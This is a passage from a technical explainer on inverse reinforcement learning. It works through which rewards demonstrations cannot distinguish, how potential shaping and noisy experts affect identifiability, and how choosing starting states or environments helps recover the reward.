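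## Working out which rewards the demonstrations cannot tell apart

A learner may be uncertain about the reward only because it has seen too few demonstrations. To isolate the uncertainty that more demonstrations of the same kind can't remove, suppose the learner has seen enough to know the expert's whole policy. Several rewards may still fit that policy equally well, and the dynamics and a model of the expert determine which ones.

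### The condition for an optimal policy

Ng and Russell gave the first answer in 2000, for an expert who never makes mistakes and a reward that depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it in matrix form. With d states, the reward is a list R of d numbers, and a policy π is optimal for R if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

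The left-hand side is a list with one number per state, and none of them may be negative. The matrices are as follows.

- P_a has d rows and d columns. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′.
- P_π is the corresponding matrix for the expert. Its row s comes from the matrix of whichever action the expert takes in s.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
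- (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s.

Multiplying the last matrix by R gives V, the expert's expected return from each state. P_πV is the expected value of the next state if the expert follows its policy, and P_aV is the expected value if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The condition is that no one-step deviation increases the expected return. This is enough to make the policy optimal, because if a longer deviation increased the return, some one-step deviation would too.

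Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms or stay where it is, and receives reward rᵢ for each step it spends in room i. The expert always goes to room 3 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its expected returns are r₁ + 9r₃ from room 1, r₂ + 9r₃ from room 2 and 10r₃ from room 3. This policy is optimal exactly when r₃ ≥ r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂, so knowing the whole policy gives only two inequalities on the three rewards. The rewards (10, 0, 20) and (0, 10, 20) both satisfy them, but if room 3 were locked, the expert would go to room 1 under the first and room 2 under the second.

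The reward (0, 0, 0) also satisfies these conditions, and it would in any environment, because any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros. An agent with this reward cares about nothing, so every policy is optimal for it. Amin and Singh point out that watching the expert in more environments therefore doesn't rule this reward out. No algorithm can always recognise an indifferent agent, because such an agent may act exactly like one with a real preference, and the algorithm would then misjudge one of them.

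Excluding the zero reward takes an extra assumption about the expert. If the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, then any action it never takes must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward. A Boltzmann expert with a zero reward would choose uniformly at random, so the Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward whenever the expert's choices are not uniform. Without such an assumption, a learner could settle on the zero reward and output any policy, since every policy is optimal under it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if an optimal expert does not use all the optimal actions, its policy gives too little information to recover even the set of optimal policies.

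*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) discusses the feasible set, which contains all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. These rewards differ in how highly they rate other policies. Some methods pick one reward from the set by a rule of thumb, such as choosing the reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Others add assumptions or data until one reward remains, and some recent ones are designed to learn the whole set.

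Learning the whole set avoids choosing one reward arbitrarily, but the set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them all. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, if the learner doesn't already know the expert's policy, the number of samples of expert behaviour it needs grows with the number of states. Allowing only rewards built from a few features makes the set smaller, but sometimes too small, because only the zero reward is left if no weighting of the features separates the expert's actions from the alternatives.

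### Changes of reward that leave behaviour alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding the same constant to every reward does too, as long as the process never ends. If it can end, adding 1 per step makes longer runs more attractive. Amin and Singh call two state rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. They prove that this happens exactly when multiplying one reward by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent.

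They regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. The ambiguity about rooms 1 and 2 is more serious because the two rewards still differ after rescaling, when they become (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). An observer could tell them apart by watching the expert in a building without room 3.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with 0 wherever a journey ends. The shaped reward is

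R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state adds its potential, and leaving the state subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The value of every action in state s therefore changes by −Φ(s). This leaves the differences between actions unchanged, so an optimal expert and a Boltzmann expert would both act as before.

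An example without discounting shows what can go wrong. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to x, while action b gives 0 and leads to y. Both paths then end with no further reward. If x has a potential of −10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for a becomes 1 − 10 = −9, the reward for b stays at 0, and leaving x gives a reward of 10.

| Journey | Total, original reward | Total, shaped reward |
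|---|---|---|
| a, then x | 1 + 0 = 1 | −9 + 10 = 1 |
| b, then y | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| *After swapping the destinations:* | | |
| a, then y | 1 + 0 = 1 | −9 + 0 = −9 |
| b, then x | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

In the first environment, an expert with either reward takes action a, but the two rewards describe different motives. Suppose a is a walk to a café. Under the original reward, the expert enjoys the walk and doesn't care about the café, while under the shaped reward, the expert hates the walk but takes it to get to the café. Potential shaping moves reward between the means and the end, and behaviour in this environment gives no evidence about which of them the reward belongs to.

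If the destinations of a and b are swapped, the two rewards no longer have the same optimal policy. The optimal policy for the shaped reward is now b, which earns 0 under the original reward, while a would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, twice that of choosing between a and b with equal probability.

The error comes from treating −9 as the reward for action a alone, when it also depended on the next state. Suppose the learner had applied the shaping formula separately to every combination of state, action and next state. Then a followed by y would be worth 1, b followed by x would be worth −10 + 10 = 0, and the agent would choose correctly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But the learner has never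 seen action a lead to y, so it cannot learn from the demonstrations that the value there should be 1.

Changing the discount can cause the same failure without any swap. In the first environment, the shaped reward makes action a worth −9 + 10γ, which is positive only if γ is above 0.9. An agent with a lower γ would choose b, even though a gives 1 immediately under the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee carries over from one discount to another if actions affect where the agent goes.

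Experts also respond only to the average reward over chance events. Suppose the mud in the route example is dry on half of all days, and the agent can't tell in advance which. A penalty of 4 every day gives the same expected return as a penalty of 1 on dry days and 7 on wet ones. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states, S′. If the mud stays dry all summer, the best route from A depends on which reward is used. The agent should still take the detour, which lowers its return by 2, if the penalty is always 4, but it should cross the mud if the penalty is 1 on dry days.

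Finally, rewards can change freely in places the expert cannot reach, such as the penalty for lava that is unreachable from A when every journey starts there. An optimal expert's trajectories also leave out every place the expert could have reached but chose not to. The only constraint on the reward in those places is that going there must not be better than what the expert did.

### Why a noisy expert reveals more

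Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of expert's demonstrations. The table assumes that the Boltzmann expert's β is known and that the optimal expert uses every optimal action.

| Change of reward | Does an optimal expert act differently? | Does a Boltzmann expert act differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | no | no |
| S′-redistribution | no | no |
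| Doubling every reward | no | yes, with fewer mistakes |
| Making a bad action even worse | no | yes, choosing it less often |

One can construct every reward that fits an optimal expert by first choosing any number ψ(s) for each state s. One then sets the rewards so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ at the next state equals ψ(s) for each optimal action and is smaller, by any amount, for every other action. This gives all the rewards with the same optimal policies. Because the shortfall can be any amount, the demonstrations give no information about how bad a mistake would be.

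A learner can use a Boltzmann expert's mistakes to infer how much better one action is than another. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals β times the difference in their values. In the route example with β = 1, the expert at A takes the detour 88.1% of the time and the mud 11.9%, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2. The detour's value is therefore 2 higher than the mud's, so m = 4. At B the expert takes the mud 99.75% of the time, which gives a difference of 6 and so l = 10. The learner could infer only that m ≥ 2 and l ≥ m from an optimal expert's choices at A and B.

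The exact answer also requires knowing that the detour costs 2 and that mud costs the same from both places. Without those assumptions, the policy reveals only the differences, 2 and 6. If β is unknown too, even the size of the differences can't be determined, because an expert with doubled rewards and half the β would behave identically.

The expert's noise lets a learner measure small losses, but in practice it is a poor way to measure large ones, which are usually the ones a cautious user wants to know about. At B the expert crosses the lava about once in 400 choices, so a patient learner can measure how often it happens. If the penalty for lava were 24, the expert would cross it about once in 485 million choices. The learner would never see a crossing and could conclude only that the penalty is large.

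Skalse and colleagues found that noise has the same advantage when a person compares pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrating one. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only which behaviour is better. If the mistakes follow a Boltzmann distribution, their frequency also shows how much better it is. A ranking alone may not be enough to predict choices when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if someone ranks three outcomes as good, middling and bad, we still don't know whether they would choose the middling one over a coin toss between the other two.

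Noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour would even reveal the exact reward of every step, because one could compare a single step with no step. In the café example, one would ask whether the expert prefers a moment in the café to nothing. Skalse and colleagues stress that these results need unlimited data and depend heavily on the precise form of the mistakes.

### Reward directions with zero curvature

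With a finite number of trajectories, some facts about the reward are slow to learn and others are impossible. Villin and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by measuring curvature. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

Let V*(θ) be the highest value that any policy can reach under the given dynamics, bonus included. The gradient of V* with respect to θ gives the expert's average feature totals, so the matrix H of second derivatives measures how those totals respond to a change of reward. If vᵀHv is large for a direction v in the space of weights, a small change of reward along v alters the expert's behaviour noticeably, and a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. If vᵀHv is zero, the behaviour stays the same, and no number of demonstrations can detect the change.

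In the route example, each journey has only one choice, so this expert acts like the Boltzmann expert. At the true reward with β = 1, the curvature is about 0.1 for the mud penalty and about 0.0001 for the lava penalty. The lava curvature is so small because journeys rarely start at B, and the expert rarely crosses lava when they do. Estimating the lava penalty as precisely as the mud penalty would take roughly 800 times as many demonstrations. If no journey starts at B, the lava curvature is exactly zero.

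The café example has a zero-curvature direction even though the expert can reach every state. Under the first dynamics, with the bonus in suitable units,

V* = log(exp(r_a + r_x) + exp(r_b + r_y)).

The shaping subtracts 10 from r_a and adds 10 to r_x. Their sum doesn't change, so V* is flat in that direction. After the swap, r_a appears with r_y and r_b with r_x, so the same change lowers r_a + r_y by 10 and raises r_b + r_x by 10. The curvature at the original reward is now about 79. Very little data would now reveal the change, which no amount of data could have revealed before the swap.

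Villin and colleagues trace zero-curvature directions to potential shaping and to changes of reward in unreachable states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when the difference between them is a zero-curvature direction. They also prove that these directions do not depend on the true weights, so finding them does not require knowing the reward. Villin and colleagues compute them from a uniformly random policy. A user who knows the dynamics and the features can therefore work out, before collecting any demonstrations, which questions about the reward are unanswerable.

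Learning goes well in the remaining directions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, once there are enough trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. But they weight the error by curvature, so errors in flat directions don't count. The main theorem assumes that every direction has some curvature, and extending it to other cases means treating rewards that differ only in flat directions as the same. The error bound can therefore be tiny even when the learner is completely wrong about whether the expert likes the café.

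Villin and colleagues also bound the regret from using the learned reward under new dynamics. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part comes from directions that matter under the new dynamics but had no curvature under any of the dynamics in which the expert demonstrated, so more demonstrations under those original dynamics cannot reduce it. In their simulations, learners that saw the expert under only one set of dynamics increasingly plateaued as the test dynamics became more varied.

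### Measuring the distance between rewards

To measure how much ambiguity is left, we need a way to measure how different two rewards are. Skalse and Abate's STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances remove the differences that don't matter in a given environment before comparing the rewards. The calculation has three steps.

1. Remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy, compute its value V in each state, and replace each reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).
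2. Divide the result by its size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference. A reward that has become zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards. In the version that Skalse and Abate use as their standard, this is half the Euclidean distance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

With a coin toss as the fixed policy, the original and shaped rewards from the café example both become 0.5 for a, −0.5 for b and 0 at x and y under the first dynamics. After the swap, the original still becomes 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, but the shaped reward becomes −9.5 for a and 9.5 for b. Dividing each result by its size makes the two exact opposites.

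| | Euclidean distance between the raw rewards | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| First dynamics | 14.1 | 0 |
| Destinations swapped | 14.1 | 1 |

The Euclidean distance is the same in both rows because it does not depend on the dynamics. The STARC distance is the smallest possible in one environment and the largest possible in the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that a STARC distance between two rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose someone switches to a policy that the second reward rates at least as highly as the old one. The loss under the first reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, is at most a constant times the distance, and for some such switch it is at least another constant times the distance. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC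 up to constant factors, so the choice between versions matters little.

By this measure, a Boltzmann expert's policy leaves no ambiguity in the environment of the demonstrations, because all the rewards that fit the policy are at distance 0 from one another. If the transition rules change at all, even slightly, some of these rewards are at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, from one another.

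The mud example shows how a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose crossing the mud earns 996 on dry days and −1,004 on wet ones. If wet and dry days are equally likely, the average is −4, as before. If the share of wet days rises from 50% to 51%, the average falls to −24 and mud looks worse than lava. If wet days instead earn 996 and dry days −1,004, the same shift raises the average to 16. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics differ, the expected reward can take any value.

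This worst case requires rewards that few people would consider plausible and that depend on the next state. Villin and colleagues rule out both properties by assuming that the weights have a known maximum size and that the reward depends only on the state and action. Then the part of the regret that demonstrations cannot reduce is limited by the square of that maximum size times the curvature of the unexplored directions under the new dynamics. A modest change of dynamics may therefore add little regret, but this conclusion depends on the assumption about plausible rewards, which the demonstrations do not test.

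### What the expert's own policy can establish

Skalse and Abate test whether every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same answer to the user's question. The results differ between the two kinds of expert. The table is again for the case where β is known and the optimal expert uses every optimal action.

| What the user wants to know | From an optimal expert's policy | From a Boltzmann expert's policy |
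|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy for the same environment | yes | yes |
| How all policies rank in that environment | usually not | yes |
| How much a particular mistake costs there | no | yes |
| An optimal policy for other dynamics or another discount | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Whether the expert values x for its own sake | no | no |

The ranking of all policies can matter even to someone who wants only the best one because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, training algorithms often fail to find it. In the route example, an optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with both the true l = 10 and l = 100. If training stops at the second-best policy, a learner with the true reward gets "detour from A, lava from B", whose nEVD is 0.27. A learner with l = 100 instead crosses mud from both places, and the nEVD of that policy under the true reward is 1.73.

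Processing the same data more cleverly can't remove the ambiguity, because if two rewards lead to the same policy, anything a learner computes from that policy alone will be the same for both.

If a learner's policy has converged to the expert's policy in every state, the learner has still identified at most an equivalence class of rewards. The class depends on the dynamics and on the assumed model of the expert. For an optimal expert, it contains all rewards with the same optimal actions. For a Boltzmann expert with a known β, it contains all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

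The learner can still conclude anything about the expert's goal that is true of every reward in the class. In the three-room example, it can conclude that the expert likes room 3 at least as much as either of the others, but not that the expert prefers room 2 to room 1. In the café example with a Boltzmann expert, it can conclude that the walk and the café together are worth 1 more than the alternative, but it can't tell which of them the expert enjoys.

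A learner that reports a single reward has to choose among the rewards that the demonstrations cannot tell apart, and it does so using a prior or a rule of thumb. A Bayesian learner makes this visible if it reports its whole posterior. The relative probabilities of these rewards are the same as in the prior, just as the odds on the lava penalty stayed at 4 to 1 however often the expert set out from A.

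## Choosing demonstrations that separate the remaining rewards

A learner that can choose its demonstrations can make them more informative in two ways. It can choose where the expert starts, which gathers evidence faster but never reveals more than the expert's whole policy would. It can also change the environment's dynamics, which may separate rewards that fit that policy equally well.

### Asking about the policy or about the reward

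Which starting place is best depends on what the learner is for. Bajgar and colleagues score each starting state by its expected information gain (EIG), the amount by which the learner expects a demonstration from there to reduce its uncertainty. For a learner that wants the reward itself, the score is

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; R | s₀, D) = H(R | D) − E[H(R | D, τ)].

Here τ is the trajectory the expert would produce from s₀, I is mutual information, and H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. To estimate the score, the learner samples rewards from its posterior and simulates an expert for each one. It then compares each simulated trajectory's probability under the reward that generated it with the trajectory's average probability over the posterior.

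After six detours from A in the route example, the learner has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the penalty for lava and almost none about mud. The expected information gain is about 0.001 bits from another demonstration at A and about 0.45 bits from one at B.

A learner that only needs a reliable policy can ignore some of this uncertainty. For its current policy π, the regret relative to an alternative action a in state s is

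ρ(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

Bajgar and colleagues sort these values into three classes: "correct" if ρ is zero, "approximately correct" if it is positive but below (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. The factor 1 − γ is there because losses add up along a journey. If every step loses less than (1 − γ)ε, the discounted total is less than (1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. Writing E for the full list of labels, the score is

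PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D).

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the criterion that regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The two scores agree for B in the route example, because whether l is 2 or 10 determines whether crossing lava is a mistake. Suppose instead that the learner knew m = 4 and considered l = 5 and l = 10 equally likely. The Reward-EIG of B would be 0.14 bits, since an expert crosses lava more often when the penalty is 5 than when it is 10. The PAC-EIG would be zero, since mud is better in both cases.

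An older rule, which Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, can waste demonstrations on this kind of question. It selects the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. In Bajgar and colleagues' example, a choice between an action worth 5 or 7 and one worth 1 scores 1 bit. A choice between two actions that are each worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise scores only 0.86 bits, so the rule selects the first state, where the best action is already known.

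### What the guarantee covers and where the aims diverge

The proof that a learner using PAC-EIG eventually meets the criterion has three steps.

1. If no policy meets the criterion yet, there is a state where the learner's current choice has a probability of at least δ/|S| of losing (1 − γ)ε or more, where |S| is the number of states.
2. The choice in that state may also be right, and a Boltzmann expert would act differently in the two cases. With |A| actions, a demonstration there therefore yields on average at least δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|) of information.
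3. The labels have a finite entropy at the start, so the learner cannot go on gaining that much forever. Dividing the initial entropy by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of demonstrations.

The second step works only if the learner's interim policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, which keeps both possibilities open. The bound grows with the square of the number of states and roughly with 1/ε², so it reaches hundreds of billions even on a small board. Bajgar and colleagues prove nothing similar for Reward-EIG.

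A weighted version of PAC-EIG did best on the board of 100 squares with two starting squares, where the two aims diverged. It multiplies each ρ(s, a) by the discounted number of visits the agent expects to make to s, so a loss of 6 at B in the route example would count as 0.3. By the 50th demonstration its policy had no regret, while the policies from Reward-EIG and the older value-at-risk rule still had some. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the improvement came from skipping squares the agent would rarely visit. Using information about regret instead of reward made little difference by itself.

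On the board of 64 squares, where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule did about equally well at learning the reward and at reducing regret, and the value-at-risk rule roughly matched them. A user could pursue either aim there with little loss. With few starting places, the weighted rule needs fewer demonstrations, but it leaves the learner without information about the squares it skipped, which increases regret if the agent later starts somewhere else.

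### Moving the walls

No choice of starting place can show whether the expert in the café example likes the walk or the café. Amin and Singh proposed letting the learner choose the environment as well. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the route. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there, y must be valuable too. With a discount factor of 0.8, it must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

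An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely can find the rewards of 100 states, to within 1% of their range, with about 20 environments. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs the states up and lets the agent either stay where it is forever or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates, and the same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent's choice changes gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best, and a binary search finds this value for all states at once.

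In the three-room example, the search would immediately distinguish (10, 0, 20) from (0, 10, 20), because they have different worst rooms. It would also show that the middle-ranked room is worth the same as an even gamble between the other two. Even an expert who never makes mistakes can reveal this, because the experimenter builds the comparison into the dynamics.

Real experimenters have less freedom and may only be able to add or remove walls in a maze. For this case, Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule that picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the expert does. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. They also tested methods that use only a single maze, on boards of 100 squares with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, and the best of these methods had an average error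 of more than 5 on its worst square.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) varies the task instead of the walls. In each task, the expert maximises the sum of a known task reward, such as points for parallel parking, and an unknown lasting reward, such as courtesy to pedestrians. A learner that can choose tasks adds a known bonus to each state and searches for the size at which the expert's decision changes. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The bonus also sets the scale of the unknown reward, as the known penalty for the detour does in the route example, leaving only an added constant undetermined.

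A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. It proposes a policy for each task, and the expert demonstrates only if the proposal is a mistake, meaning that it loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward it has not ruled out and acts on the reward at the centre. Each mistake yields a constraint that cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. If the reward has d unknown numbers, each mistake reduces the ellipsoid's volume to at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of what it was, a reduction of about 4% when d is 10. The number of mistakes is therefore at most of order d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more about the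 reward.

### How different two environments must be

Two environments can be enough if the expert's choices are noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the expert's policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves one number per state undetermined. Adding a second, sufficiently different environment with the same reward determines the reward up to a single added constant.

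The café example shows how. Let A be the reward for action a minus the reward for b, and let X be the reward at x minus the reward at y. Under the original dynamics, the logarithm of the odds that the expert picks a over b is A + X. With the destinations swapped, it is A − X. An expert who picks a 73% of the time in both environments has log-odds of 1 and 1, so A = 1 and X = 0, and it is the walk that the expert enjoys. An expert with the shaped reward would have log-odds of 1 and −19, so A = −9 and X = 10, and the café is the attraction. (In practice the learner would never see this expert choose a after the swap, so it could conclude only that X is large and A is negative.)

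The general test uses potential shaping. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if one can shape the true reward with one potential in the first environment and with another in the second and arrive at the same new reward. That reward would fit the expert's behaviour in both. Two environments are therefore sufficiently different if the equation

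Φ(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] = Ψ(s) − γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)] for every state s and action a

has no solutions except constant Φ and Ψ. The expectations are over the next state under each environment's transition rules. The equation is linear in 2n unknown potentials, so a computer can check it before anyone demonstrates anything.

The equation has separate discounts γ₁ and γ₂ because experts who weigh the future differently can also reveal the reward. In the café example, the log-odds under a discount of γ are A + γX, so a patient and an impatient expert with the same tastes would be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) covers two experts who differ only in their discounts, as well as experts in two or three different environments.

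All these results assume that the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, so Skalse and Abate's proof that any change of dynamics can prevent transfer does not apply to them. They also assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that conditions that guarantee transfer when the policies are known may not do so when the learner has only finitely many demonstrations.

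A small change to the café example shows why. Suppose the second environment sends the agent to the usual place 90% of the time and to the other place 10% of the time, instead of always swapping the destinations. The log-odds in that environment are then A + 0.8X, so the two environments still determine A and X exactly. But X is five times the difference between the two log-odds, so if the learner estimates each one to within 0.1, its error in X can be as large as 1. With the full swap, the error would be at most 0.1.

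"Sufficiently different" is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. One measure is the angle between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. This angle is 90 degrees for the full swap and about 6 degrees for the slight change.

### Choosing among the dynamics on offer

Villin and colleagues turn this into a procedure for a learner with a fixed list of dynamics and a limited number of demonstrations. A robotics lab, for instance, can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The aim is to learn a reward whose worst regret across the list is as small as possible.

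The reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ. After each round, the learner picks the θ that minimises

Σᵢ [V*ᵢ(θ) − θ · φ̂ᵢ],

where V*ᵢ(θ) is the best achievable value under the dynamics of round i and φ̂ᵢ is the expert's observed feature total. Leaving aside the limit on the size of θ, the minimum is where the learner's own feature totals, summed over rounds, match the expert's. Villin and colleagues also remove the zero-curvature directions from each term, so that chance variation in the demonstrations can't push θ along directions about which they contain no information.

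The rest of the method concerns which dynamics to use next. Write H_P for the curvature matrix under dynamics P, and H_k for the sum of the curvature matrices from the k rounds so far. The information gain of P is

g_k(P) = the largest value of vᵀH_P v / vᵀH_k v over all directions v that the list can reveal.

The gain g_k(P) is large when behaviour under P depends strongly on some part of the reward that the demonstrations so far have barely constrained. Once the estimate is reasonably accurate, the regret under P is at most about g_k(P) times a measure of the remaining estimation error. The dynamics with the largest gain are therefore the most informative to observe, and also the ones where the learner may do worst.

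The learner can't calculate these gains at the start, because the curvature depends on the unknown θ. The procedure therefore has two phases.

1. In the warm-up, the learner requests a demonstration under each of the available dynamics in turn.
2. In the active phase, it calculates the gains at its current estimate of θ and requests a demonstration under the dynamics with the largest one.

Suppose a list contains ten copies of the original café environment and one copy with the destinations swapped. Cycling through the list for 110 demonstrations gives 100 of the original and 10 of the swapped one. In this example, each environment's gain is one divided by the number of demonstrations of its kind so far, so an active learner ends with about 55 of each.

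Villin and colleagues prove that, after n rounds of m demonstrations, the regret under any dynamics P is at most of order

d*d_U/(nm) + g_⊥(P)B²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the list can reveal, and d* is a related measure that allows for noise in the expert's feature totals. The quantity g_⊥(P) is the curvature under P in directions that nothing on the list reveals, and B is the largest size allowed for θ. The first term, the part of the regret that more demonstrations can reduce, doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list. The second is zero for dynamics on the list, but for any others, only a better list can reduce it.

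### Ten random environments and a hundred mazes

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list contained ten dynamics, and Villin and colleagues controlled how well a reward learned under one would transfer to the rest. When the ten were equivalent, all methods performed similarly, and plain imitation was competitive. Active selection helped most on "arbitrarily diverse" lists, where some dynamics resembled each other and others were unlike the rest. On "uniformly diverse" lists, where all pairs differed to a similar degree, active selection ended up performing about as well as taking turns among the dynamics.

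After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 dynamics it had never seen. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert's policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
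| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a direct copy of the expert's policy, on both kinds of list. The learned reward transferred better than the copied policy, as rewards are supposed to, only when the learner had seen the expert under several dynamics. On uniformly diverse lists, most of the benefit came from that variety, since cycling through the list was nearly as good as choosing from it.

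The second task was a maze of 49 squares with three goals of unknown value. The list held 100 mazes with random walls, some of them unsolvable. Active selection without a warm-up reached the same worst-case regret after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100, one per maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

The active learner often chose unsolvable mazes, where every goal was walled off but the rest of the maze was open. The expert wandered at random in these mazes. Unlike random behaviour in the jail, this showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same, because an expert who preferred some squares would have gone to them.

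The guarantee applies only to the version with a warm-up, which did slightly worse in both experiments. The warm-up length that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. They suspect that the active rule covers the neglected directions early even without a warm-up, but they have no proof.

All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the rewards were linear in known features. The learner must also compute an optimal policy for each of the dynamics it has used, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. It is an open question whether the method works with neural-network rewards or continuous control. The method also requires someone who can change the environment without changing what the expert wants.

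### When no more demonstrations can be had

Sometimes the expert has left or the environment can't be changed. The learner must then act on the rewards that remain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over all of them:

x* = argmin over x of [max over remaining r of L(r, x)].

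Here x may be a policy, a prediction or a reward, and L(r, x) is the loss from using x if r is the true reward. They call the worst-case loss of x* the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use. If uninformativeness is too high, the data can't support that use, no matter how the learner processes them.

In their example, Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The learner has six pieces of evidence about her tastes and must estimate how much she prefers one route past these objects to another. The rewards that fit the evidence put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the interval includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which route Alice prefers, and the estimate of 0.2, with a possible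 error of 0.82, should not be reported as if it settled the question.

In the route example, a learner that has seen only detours from A and now starts from B doesn't know whether l is 2 or 10. Crossing the mud loses 2 if l = 2, and crossing the lava loses 6 if l = 10, so mud has the smaller worst case among fixed choices. Choosing lava at random a quarter of the time lowers the worst-case expected loss to 1.5, which is the same for both values of l. A learner that minimised its *average* loss under the posterior would cross the lava, because the expected penalty is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, compared with 4 for mud. Neither answer is wrong, because the data can't remove the uncertainty about l and the learners handle it differently.

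If the learner has to report a reward, the robust choice may be one that it has already ruled out. For example, if l must be either 2 or 10, the value with the smallest worst-case error is 6. Lazzati and Metelli call this possibility counterintuitive. A robust reward is therefore a poor description of what the expert wants, even when it is a sensible hedge.

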